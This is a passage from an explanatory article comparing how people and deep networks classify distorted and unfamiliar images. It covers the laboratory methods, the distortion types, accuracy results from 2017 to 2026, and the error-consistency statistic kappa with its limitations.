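# How people and deep networks classify distorted and unfamiliar images

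## What is compared when people and networks classify distorted images?

Image classification means assigning a picture to a category, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. People do this in a fraction of a second. Since 2012 the best programs for the task have been deep networks, many-layered programs whose numerical settings come from training on labelled examples. Networks now classify clear photographs at least as accurately as people do, so researchers also test both on distorted images. A distortion is a controlled change to an image, such as blur, noise or a change of style, that leaves its correct category the same. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under distortion. Vision scientists run these tests to learn whether a network is a good model of human sight. Engineers run them because networks have to work in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a self-driving car has to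 recognise a cyclist through confetti even if no confetti appeared in its training images.

### From pixels to a category

A network's input is a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, or about 150,000 numbers in all. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe the network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength (the weights). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to the total and passes the result on. The numbers that the layers compute are the network's representation of the image. The last layer has one unit per category, and each outputs a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative.

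A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score for category $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The category with the highest probability counts as the network's answer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran a photograph of a cat through ResNet-50, a widely used network. The output was 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat, with the rest spread over other categories. Softmax always distributes the full 100%, even for an image of pure static, and a high probability doesn't prove that the image contained anything to recognise.

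A network's weights start out random and are set by training. The training program feeds in a batch of labelled photographs, checks how much probability the network gave to each correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised those probabilities overall. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. Most of the networks studied here were trained on photographs from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. In the yearly ImageNet contest, entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million images and then had to classify 50,000 new ones. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the program's top five. By that measure, the network AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner. The best networks later reached error rates below 1%.

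Three types of network recur in the experiments. A convolutional network (CNN), the standard design until about 2020, scans the image with small learned filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, so it can match a picture to words or describe it.

### The laboratory test

The usual method for giving people and networks the same test comes from the University of Tübingen. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used it for twelve kinds of distortion in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, and later experiments have reused it with small changes.

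The first problem is choosing the categories. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, but most people cannot name them and just say "dog". Psychologists call this everyday middle level of naming the basic level, and people strongly prefer it. In a 1976 experiment described in Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed people pictures and asked for the first name that came to mind. They collected 1,595 basic-level names, 14 more specific ones and one more general one. The Tübingen group therefore chose 16 basic categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). They sorted ImageNet's classes into these categories using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. About a quarter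 of the ImageNet classes, 227 of them, fall under one of the 16.

Each trial takes 2.2 seconds. The participant sits in a dark room with their chin on a rest. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise (the mask) for another 200 milliseconds. A screen with 16 icons then appears for 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicks on one, guessing if unsure. Participants missed the click in about 2% of trials, and these trials count as errors.

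The 2018 test showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, to limit feedback in the brain. The networks in that test pass an image through their layers once, from input to output. The human brain also has many connections that run backwards, and with enough time a person can reconsider a first impression. People can recognise an ordinary object in 200 milliseconds, and the mask then interferes with further processing. Together, the brief view and the mask limit feedback as far as an experimenter can without intervening directly in the brain, though nobody thinks they remove it, and researchers disagree about whether so brief a view is fair to people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) let participants look for 2.5 seconds, so human scores from the two set-ups are not interchangeable.

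People have to click one of 16 options so that every trial can be scored as right or wrong. If they could type any answer, someone would have to decide whether "puppy" or "some animal" was correct. The fixed menu also gives people and networks the same choices, and means that blind guessing succeeds 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.

The network then gets the same images. If its output covers 1,000 classes, the experimenters have to pool the probabilities into the 16 categories. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues ignored all classes outside these categories, added up the probabilities within each category and took the largest total. For the cat photograph above, "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" would together give "cat" at least 74.4%, and "grey fox" would be ignored because fox is not one of the 16 categories.

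Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, averaged the probabilities of the classes in each category instead of adding them, because adding gives an advantage to categories with more classes. Suppose a network shown a badly distorted image assigns 0.3% to each of 110 dog classes and 5% to each of five cat classes. The dog total is 33% and the cat total 25%, so "dog" wins only because ImageNet has so many breeds. The averages are 0.3% and 5%, so "cat" wins. Averaging treats the 16 categories as equally likely before the image is seen, which matches how the experimenters choose their images. Geirhos and colleagues could also have retrained the last layer to give 16 outputs, but retraining involves many small decisions, any of which might bias the result.

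Vision-language models don't need the pooling. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested such models by comparing the representation of the image with that of each of the 16 category names, averaged over 80 stock phrases containing the name. The model's answer was the category whose representation was most similar to the image's.

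The experiments use few people and many trials. Each of the 2018 experiments had between three and six participants, and together they came to 82,880 trials. Vision scientists prefer this to testing many people online because in the laboratory they can control the timing, the screen and the viewing distance. But in 2018 each participant saw a different random selection of images, which is enough to measure accuracy but not to test whether two people misclassify the same images. For the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues therefore collected 85,120 new trials from 90 participants and showed everyone within each experiment exactly the same images.

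### What the distortions do to a picture

A test image might be a photograph of a small bird on a branch, 256 pixels wide. For most of the distortions, the experimenters first convert it to greyscale. Most distortions come in up to eight strengths, from no change to an image nobody can recognise.

- Lowered contrast pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a contrast of 5% squeezes the whole picture into the range from 0.475 to 0.525. The bird is still there in full detail, but as if behind thick fog.
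- Uniform noise adds a separate random amount to each pixel, after a cut in contrast to 30%. The bird sinks into something like the static on an old television. A relative, salt-and-pepper noise, turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white.
- Blur, or low-pass filtering, removes fine detail. The feathers go first, then the beak and the twigs, until a dark smudge on a lighter ground remains.
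- High-pass filtering does the opposite. The experimenters subtract a blurred copy from the original, which leaves thin outlines of beak, wing and branch on flat grey. At the harshest settings the outlines fade out too.
- Phase scrambling needs a little mathematics. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions, each with a strength and a position (its phase). Scrambling leaves the strengths alone and shifts the positions at random, by up to 180 degrees. There is as much coarse and fine structure as before, but the waves no longer line up to form edges, and the bird dissolves into cloudy streaks.
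- Style transfer uses a network to repaint the picture. The bird keeps its outline and its pose, and its surface takes on the brushwork of some painting.

The 2018 set also has rotated pictures, pictures with inverted colours, pictures whose wave strengths are all set to a common average, and three versions of a warping effect called eidolons. The 2021 set adds sketches, edge drawings, black silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which use style transfer to combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. Cue-conflict images are not strictly distortions, because they have no obvious correct category, and participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

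### Unfamiliar to whom?

Many papers call such pictures out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images a system was trained on, so the same picture can be out-of-distribution for one network and ordinary for another. Heavy noise is new to a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but many recent models were trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including grainy and blurred ones. Li and colleagues searched one such collection and easily found examples resembling the distortions in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test that includes noise, blur and weather effects. They also used a network's features to measure how far the test images were from the web collection. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for six artificial distortions they designed to be rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. A good score on blurred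 images may therefore mean that a model generalises well, or only that it was trained on similar images.

The term "out-of-distribution" is even harder to apply to people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out that humans have no finite, controlled training set to compare a picture with; they learn from a lifetime of varied experience that nobody has recorded. Everyone has looked through rain, fog and dirty windows, but nobody knows how much that helps them recognize a phase-scrambled bird, which hardly anyone has seen before. For people, Xu and colleagues replace the term with a scale of how hard each distortion is for human participants. Elsewhere, the safest reading of "out-of-distribution" is "unlike this particular network's training images", with no claim about what is new to the people in the comparison.

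### Categories with better and worse members

The forced click also does not record that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, used lists of items that people had rated for typicality, meaning how well each item fitted their idea of the category. For furniture, chair and sofa were rated highest, and vase and telephone lowest. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members share many attributes with other members of their category and few with members of neighbouring ones. People are unsure about items at the edge of a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to judge 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" on two occasions. The students reliably agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers on clear cases, but not on in-between ones, such as whether bookends are furniture. The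 16 categories of the laboratory test were chosen to be unambiguous, and each click is scored as right or wrong, so accuracy on this test leaves out most of the gradation. A network's probabilities are graded too, but they show how its output is divided among competing categories, which need not match how typical the pictured bird is.

### Accuracy, errors and cues

Researchers can compare three things using people's clicks and the networks' outputs. The first is accuracy, the share of images that each side gets right. The second is errors, including which images each side gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives. The third is the cues behind the answers, such as an object's outline or surface texture. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, the first version of the Tübingen study, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) argued that a good model of behaviour should do more than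 reproduce people's overall accuracy, and should ideally predict their response on each trial.

A person and a network with equal accuracy may make different errors. If each classifies 80 of 100 distorted images correctly, they may fail on the same 20 images or on two sets of 20 with no image in common. Raw agreement can also mislead, because it is high whenever both observers are nearly always right. Two observers who are each 95% correct will both be right on at least 90% of the images, even if they never fail on the same one. Researchers therefore use a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance.

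Equal accuracy also doesn't show which cues a person or network uses. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, and things shaped like cats have cat fur. A person who goes by the outline and a network that goes by the fur can therefore both answer "cat" for thousands of photographs. Distortions begin to separate the two cues, because blur destroys fur sooner than it destroys an outline. The cat with elephant skin separates them directly, because its outline and its skin lead to different answers.

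## Do people still recognise distorted images better than networks?

In 2017 people recognised distorted images much better than networks did. By 2021 the best networks had caught up on average, and in 2025 the best models beat the best people on several distortions that were probably new to the models. People still do better on some kinds of image, such as strongly blurred ones. The networks' training images also changed over these years, so accuracy figures from different years don't measure quite the same thing.

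### 2017: blurred and noisy dogs

By 2017 networks classified clean photographs more accurately than people did. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, quote a top-five error rate on ImageNet of 3.57% for a leading network and 5.1% for people. They wanted to know whether networks also matched people on distorted images. Distortion destroys information, so accuracy should fall for both. If both lost about the same amount of accuracy, the images were probably hard to classify. But if people did much better, the images still contained information that the networks had failed to use.

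Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people online and asked them to sort photographs into ten breeds of dog, with example pictures of each breed available. After studying the examples, people got 92.9% of clean images right. They were then tested on images with five levels of blur or random noise. Dodge and Karam showed the most distorted version of each image first. If the participant got it right, they counted the milder versions as right too. If not, they showed a milder version later. This kept people from recognising a blurred dog because they remembered the clear one.

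On the same test, three CNNs were about as accurate as people on clean images but far less accurate on distorted ones. At high distortion, the networks assigned most images to the same one or two breeds. Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned the networks (trained them further) on blurred or noisy images. Accuracy rose but stayed well below the human level. Noise reduced the networks' accuracy more than blur did, while people had more trouble with blur.

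The fine-tuning was not a strong test of what networks can learn, because Dodge and Karam had only 250 training photographs, 25 for each breed.

### 2018: training on the distortion itself

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to the twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials described earlier. They tested ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, three CNNs trained on ImageNet. The networks did about as well as people when the only change to a picture was that its colours were removed or inverted. People did better on the other ten distortions. The difference was small for low contrast, phase scrambling and equalised wave strengths, and larger for noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three eidolon effects.

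As the images got worse, the networks also fell back on a few favourite answers. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of all answers that went to category $i$. An observer who uses the 16 categories equally often scores 4 bits, and one who always gives the same answer scores 0. Every category had the same number of test images, so an unbiased observer should stay close to 4, and people roughly did. ResNet-152 labelled almost everything under strong noise a bottle, and it mostly labelled phase-scrambled pictures dogs or birds. One could spread a network's answers out by drawing them at random from its probabilities instead of always taking the highest, but Geirhos and colleagues found that this sharply reduces accuracy.

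None of these networks had been trained on distorted images, so their errors may have come only from a lack of such training. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues trained several versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, with 16 outputs instead of 1,000. They used the ImageNet photographs that belong to the 16 categories, about a fifth of the collection. They trained one network on ordinary colour photographs and each of the others on a single kind of altered image, such as blurred or noisy ones, with the strength of the distortion varying at random from image to image.

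Each specialised network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had been trained on. An ordinary CNN can therefore learn to classify heavily distorted images without the brain's more complicated wiring. Dodge and Karam's networks had done worse than people after the same kind of training, probably because they were trained on so few images.

The specialised networks did much worse on distortions they had not trained on. On these, they were slightly better than the network trained on ordinary photographs in a few cases and worse in others. The most striking failure involved uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which look much alike to a person. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was at chance on uniform noise, and a network trained on uniform noise did hardly better on salt-and-pepper noise.

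Training on a single distortion may be too narrow, so Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on everything except one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks became accurate on all eight kinds of image they trained on, but they reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. Random guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise gets above 70%. Some networks trained on an equal mix of uniform noise and one other distortion did improve on distortions outside the mix. But the networks trained on these mixes had also trained for twice as long, and longer training on uniform noise alone brought gains too.

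The results suggest that the network learned patterns that separate chairs from clocks in pictures with one particular kind of speckle, but are of little use with another. If it had learned what a chair looks like and, separately, how to ignore speckle, it should have coped with both kinds of noise. The experiment doesn't reveal what the patterns are. Lost information can't explain the failure, because a network of the same design scored above 70% on the same noise after training on it.

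Geirhos and colleagues had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons led them to expect that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise. They also argued that people's success must involve real generalisation, because people have had no practice with many of the exact distortions in the test. Engineers can't get the same result by training a network on every distortion, because the possible distortions are endless.

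### 2021: larger training sets

Three years later, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of images. Twelve used the 2018 distortions. The rest were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and pictures given the style of a painting. They scored each model by its average accuracy over the 17 sets, weighted equally. They left out undistorted images and any distortion so strong that people averaged below 20% accuracy.

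Of the 52 models, 24 were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet, which scored between 40.1% and 62.1%. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images with labels generated by another network, scored highest at 82.9%, far above the human average. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images came next with 73.3%, also above the human average. CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, trained on 400 million images and their captions and scored 70.8%, close to the human average.

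The number of training images mattered more than anything else Geirhos and colleagues examined. ResNet-50 scored 55.9% after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. A close variant trained on 14 million reached 65.4%, and a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million reached 67.7%. The large vision transformer gained less from extra data. It scored 70.6% with ImageNet alone and 73.3% with 14 million images.

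A regression over all 52 models, which tests several influences at once, supported the same conclusion. Training on more than ImageNet had a clear effect on accuracy ($p < 10^{-8}$). Being a transformer rather than a CNN had no significant effect by itself ($p = 0.86$), though it changed how much the extra data helped. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because other groups had built most of the models, and those trained on more data often differed in their labels and training methods too.

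Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, did about as well as standard CNNs. One family of them, SimCLR, did better on noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, but networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images were randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a network. The stronger this training was, the worse the networks handled ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees reduced their accuracy by 50%.

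People still did better than the models on five of the 17 test sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. All five remove or replace the object's surface texture. The repainted pictures do too, but the best models did better than people on those, so the loss of texture can't be the whole explanation. The models' good overall average also depends on the choice of test sets. People would have compared better if the tests had included more sketches and fewer kinds of noise.

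Averaging over strengths hides a further pattern. Xu and colleagues built their scale of human difficulty from the 2021 data. They converted each accuracy $a$ into a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Then they computed

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are people's average logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. The more negative $\Delta$ is, the harder people found the distortion. A certain amount of blur and a certain amount of high-pass filtering can look nothing alike and still get about the same score.

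On this scale, models typically beat people on nearly clean images, while people often beat models under strong blur. Human accuracy also varied less than model accuracy from one distortion to another. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not reliably do better than guessing, so a model's lead there would be little evidence about human sight. The 2021 participants might also have scored higher if they had seen each image for longer. Xu and colleagues included the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP, but none of the large multimodal systems of 2026.

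### 2025: distortions that are rare on the web

More training data raised accuracy, but it also made the test harder to interpret, because training pictures from the web include many that are noisy or blurred. Geirhos and colleagues had raised this problem in 2021, when they thought CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures but few that resembled eidolons or cue-conflict images.

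This is a serious worry because networks in the 2018 experiments could beat people on a distortion they had trained on without being robust in general. Rising scores on familiar distortions could therefore reflect the same kind of practice on a larger scale.

Li and colleagues built the LAION-C test around six distortions that should be rare even on the web. As evidence that these distortions are new to recent models, they cited the models' accuracy as well as the distance measurement described earlier. The models had similar accuracy on the older ImageNet-C test, but on LAION-C their accuracy varied widely and was mostly much lower. This is weaker evidence than the distance measurement, because an image can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar. For example, one of the six distortions hides 92% of the object at its strongest setting.

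Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials. There were again 16 categories, but some were new, such as fish, snake, fruit and musical instrument. Each distortion came in five strengths. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, instead of the earlier 200 milliseconds, and then two seconds to answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The "best model" is the best of the 18 for which they list full scores.

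| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small photographs of matching colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
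| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Pastes up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto it | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best person did better than the best model on mosaics and equally well on glitched images. The best model was slightly ahead on vertical lines, but people did better than every model when that distortion was at its strongest. On the other three distortions, the best model was ahead by between 18 and 41 percentage points.

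The top model, a very large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% across all six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. But EVA did slightly worse than the average person on mosaics and about the same on glitched images.

The "best person" average of 55.2% is not one person's score, because it combines the best scores on each distortion, which could come from different participants. Each participant saw only two distortions, so only about six people saw each one. Comparing the best of dozens of models with the best of about six people favours the models. The averages also depend on how strong Li and colleagues made each distortion. They adjusted the strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or one particular vision transformer would be reduced to guessing.

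The models may also have classified some images correctly without recognising the object. Even the mildest stickers cover about two-thirds of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models classify such images partly from whatever background remains visible, as one might guess "boat" from a patch of water. A correct guess of this kind can be useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised the object.

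Li and colleagues tested whether models scored low on LAION-C because the distortions had removed all information about the category. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. For stickers they report a rise from 24.6% to 67.4%, but their figures for the five distortion strengths average to a smaller rise, from about 45% to 61%. The two sets of figures also disagree for geometric shapes, so the exact model scores on stickers and geometric shapes are uncertain.

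The fine-tuned model improved on every distortion, so the images contain usable information. The strongest stickers may be an exception, since the model still reached only 14.3% on them. As in 2018, doing well on a distortion after training on it doesn't show that the model could handle a new one. Li and colleagues think the model probably relied on features that people don't use, and they advise against training on LAION-C to make models more robust.

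### Multimodal models in 2026

Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 54.1% on LAION-C and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%. Both beat the average person, and GPT-4o came within about a point of the combined best-person score. When GPT-4o got a stickered picture wrong, its answer was typically based on what the stickers showed. Both models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so current multimodal models would probably score higher.

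More recent models still have odd weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 49 kinds of image change. The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures instead of sorting them into 16 categories. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, nine of the models scored between 85% and 91% with clean images. Most mild distortions lowered scores by a percentage point or less, and even heavy noise and compression often had little effect.

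Changes to the layout of the pixels lowered scores much more. Each model's score fell by 26 to 34 points in its worst case, usually a heavy resampling of the image or an elastic warp. Mild "glass blur", which scrambles pixels locally as frosted glass does, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while a drastic cut in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this is because vision transformers cut an image into patches, and warping and resampling disturb the patterns inside each patch, but they did not test this.

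Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, but some of that drop may come from questions whose right answer changes when the picture is flipped, such as what is at the top. Saxena and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether people would have lost fewer points.

*DistortBench* (2026) does compare models with people, but on the different task of naming the distortion and its severity instead of the object. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The best of 18 models scored 61.9%, the average person 60.2%, and a majority vote among people 65.7%. The majority vote covered only 233 images, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 59.4% to 71.5%, so the best model may be as accurate as the vote.

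## Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two people tend to misclassify the same images, and so do two networks, but a person and a network have fewer errors in common. Training on more images has made some networks' errors more like people's, but averaged over many distortions, every network in these experiments still matched people's errors less closely than people matched each other's. The size of this gap is hard to estimate because the usual measure of shared errors depends on accuracy and needs many trials.

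### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency as an application of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. Here, two observers agree on an image if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. Error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is the share of images on which the observers agree, and $c_{exp}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, then

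$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Suppose they are actually both right on 68 images and both wrong on 8. The observed agreement is then 0.76, and $\kappa = (0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.25$. They share twice as many errors as expected by chance, but each still makes 12 errors that the other avoids.

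Kappa is 1 if the two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved that when both observers are equally accurate, a kappa between 0 and 1 is the share of images on which one would have to copy the other to produce that level of agreement. For example, kappa is 0.25 if one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a quarter of the images and works independently on the rest.

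The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading, because the measure also counts shared correct answers. An appendix to *Beyond accuracy* explains that the name refers to errors because people and networks are right most of the time, so mainly their few errors show whether they work differently.

Two observers can have a high kappa and still use different methods. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to sorting a list, where two programs can work in different ways and always produce the same result. A kappa near zero is better evidence that the methods differ, since two observers who use the same method should find the same images hard. But people make random slips, so even two people with the same method wouldn't reach 1. A fair test of a network therefore compares its kappa with a person to the kappa between two people.

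### Why a very accurate model can score low

Kappa depends on accuracy even though it corrects for chance agreement. Suppose a model gets 98% of the images right and a person gets 70%. The agreement expected by chance is $0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.692$. They can both be right on at most 70% of the images and both wrong on at most 2%, so their agreement cannot exceed 0.72. Kappa therefore cannot exceed $(0.72 - 0.692)/(1 - 0.692)$, or about 0.09, even if the person fails on every image the model gets wrong.

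If the model makes no errors but the person makes some, kappa is exactly 0. If neither makes any errors, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

So a low kappa for a very accurate model may only mean that the model is more accurate than people. This matters more as models improve. On LAION-C's luminance checkerboard, for instance, the best model was 98.6% accurate and the average person 53.1%, which limits kappa to at most about 0.03.

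A measure of similarity can reasonably count a large difference in accuracy between two observers, but a single number then mixes how often they fail with which images they fail on. Klein and colleagues suggest making the images hard enough that people get about half of them right. Kappa then equals the share of copied results, whatever the model's accuracy. It would still be at most 0.04 for a model that is 98% accurate, because such a model can't have copied much from someone who is wrong half the time.

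High accuracy also makes kappa unstable. Suppose two observers see 99 images. Both are right on 96, both are wrong on one, and each alone is wrong on one of the other two. Their kappa is 0.49, but if they both fail on one more image, kappa rises to 0.66.

Estimates of kappa are imprecise even when observers make a moderate number of errors. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers whose true kappa was 0.5. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and models in the 2021 benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracy above 90%.

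### Networks that fail like other networks

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. They used plain ImageNet photographs and three kinds of altered image: edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. The table gives the average kappa for pairs of people and for pairs of networks.

| Images | Two people | Two networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cue-conflict images | 0.33 | 0.62 |
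| Edge drawings | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other, even when the networks' designs differed considerably. The most consistent pair on the edge drawings was an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from another family, with a kappa of 0.79.

Kappa between networks and people was close to zero on cue-conflict images and edge drawings. On these images, AlexNet, from 2012, was about as consistent with people as networks that were much more accurate on ImageNet. More accurate networks made errors that were more human-like on silhouettes but slightly less human-like on ordinary photographs.

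The cue-conflict result needs some care because error consistency requires a right answer for every image, and these images have no obvious one. People were more accurate than the networks, which suggests that Geirhos and colleagues counted the shape's category as correct. If so, a network that answered by texture would be wrong on most of the images, and that alone would make its kappa with people low. The edge drawings don't have this problem, but there were only 160 of them.

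Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of monkeys and humans. It has feedback connections, which ordinary CNNs lack, and its designers called it the best current model of this part of the brain because it predicted brain activity and several kinds of behaviour well. On cue-conflict images, its kappa with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.080 for AlexNet and 0.331 between people. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so the feedback connections had hardly changed which images the network got wrong.

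### More data, and somewhat more human errors

In the 2021 benchmark, the best models were at least as accurate as people on average, but they still differed from people in which images they got wrong. Averaged over the 17 sets of images, error consistency was substantially lower between models and people than between one person and another, although the gap was smaller for some models trained on more data. Without the correction for chance, these models would have seemed to agree with people nearly as much as people agree with each other.

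CLIP came closest to people. Noisy Student, the most accurate model of all, did poorly, although it had trained on nearly as many images as CLIP. A large training set is therefore not enough by itself. Geirhos and colleagues found that the results fell into two groups:

- On the five sets where people were still more accurate than the models, such as sketches and blurred images, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On sketches, CLIP and the networks trained on 940 million images were more consistent with people than with standard networks.
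- On the other 12 sets, the best models were more accurate than people. More accurate models were no more consistent with people on these, and the gap stayed large.

Some of this pattern may arise because unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. This limit rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people, then falls as the model surpasses them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes part of the low consistency between people and models to differences in accuracy. It compared networks with data from monkeys' brains and found an average kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.22 between two monkeys. This gap is smaller than the one in the human experiments.

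Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data to see which conclusions hold despite measurement error. They randomly resampled the trials thousands of times and recalculated every model's score. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with any model. The differences between models were much less certain, and each model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, where CLIP was first for error consistency but any of the top ten models could have been second.

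Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks fail on the same images because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training photographs. These shortcuts are cues that happen to work in that collection. If so, changing the training images should affect a network's errors more than changing its design. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, a CNN of a different design trained on the same photographs, and with another ResNet-50 trained on repainted versions of them. On edge drawings, the first ResNet-50's kappa was 0.68 with VGG-16 and only 0.10 with the other ResNet-50. On silhouettes the two values were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, so training images don't fully explain the shared errors.

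Later tests gave broadly similar results. On the newer distortions of LAION-C, Li and colleagues measured kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. They showed each image to only one person, so they could not measure agreement between people for comparison. Wolff and colleagues have since made networks' errors more human-like by blurring the images before classification.

### Does the difference come from later thought?

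Networks predict activity in the brain's visual areas fairly well, which is puzzling if they and people fail on different images. One possible explanation is that networks model the first few moments of human vision well, but people's answers diverge from theirs later, when feedback and memory contribute. If so, people should make more network-like errors when they have less time.

In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested this by showing people images for 8 to 267 milliseconds. They used only eight categories, and people answered on a touchscreen within 800 milliseconds in most of the experiment. Each participant completed 5,760 trials. They compared the participants with ten networks, including old CNNs and two versions of CLIP.

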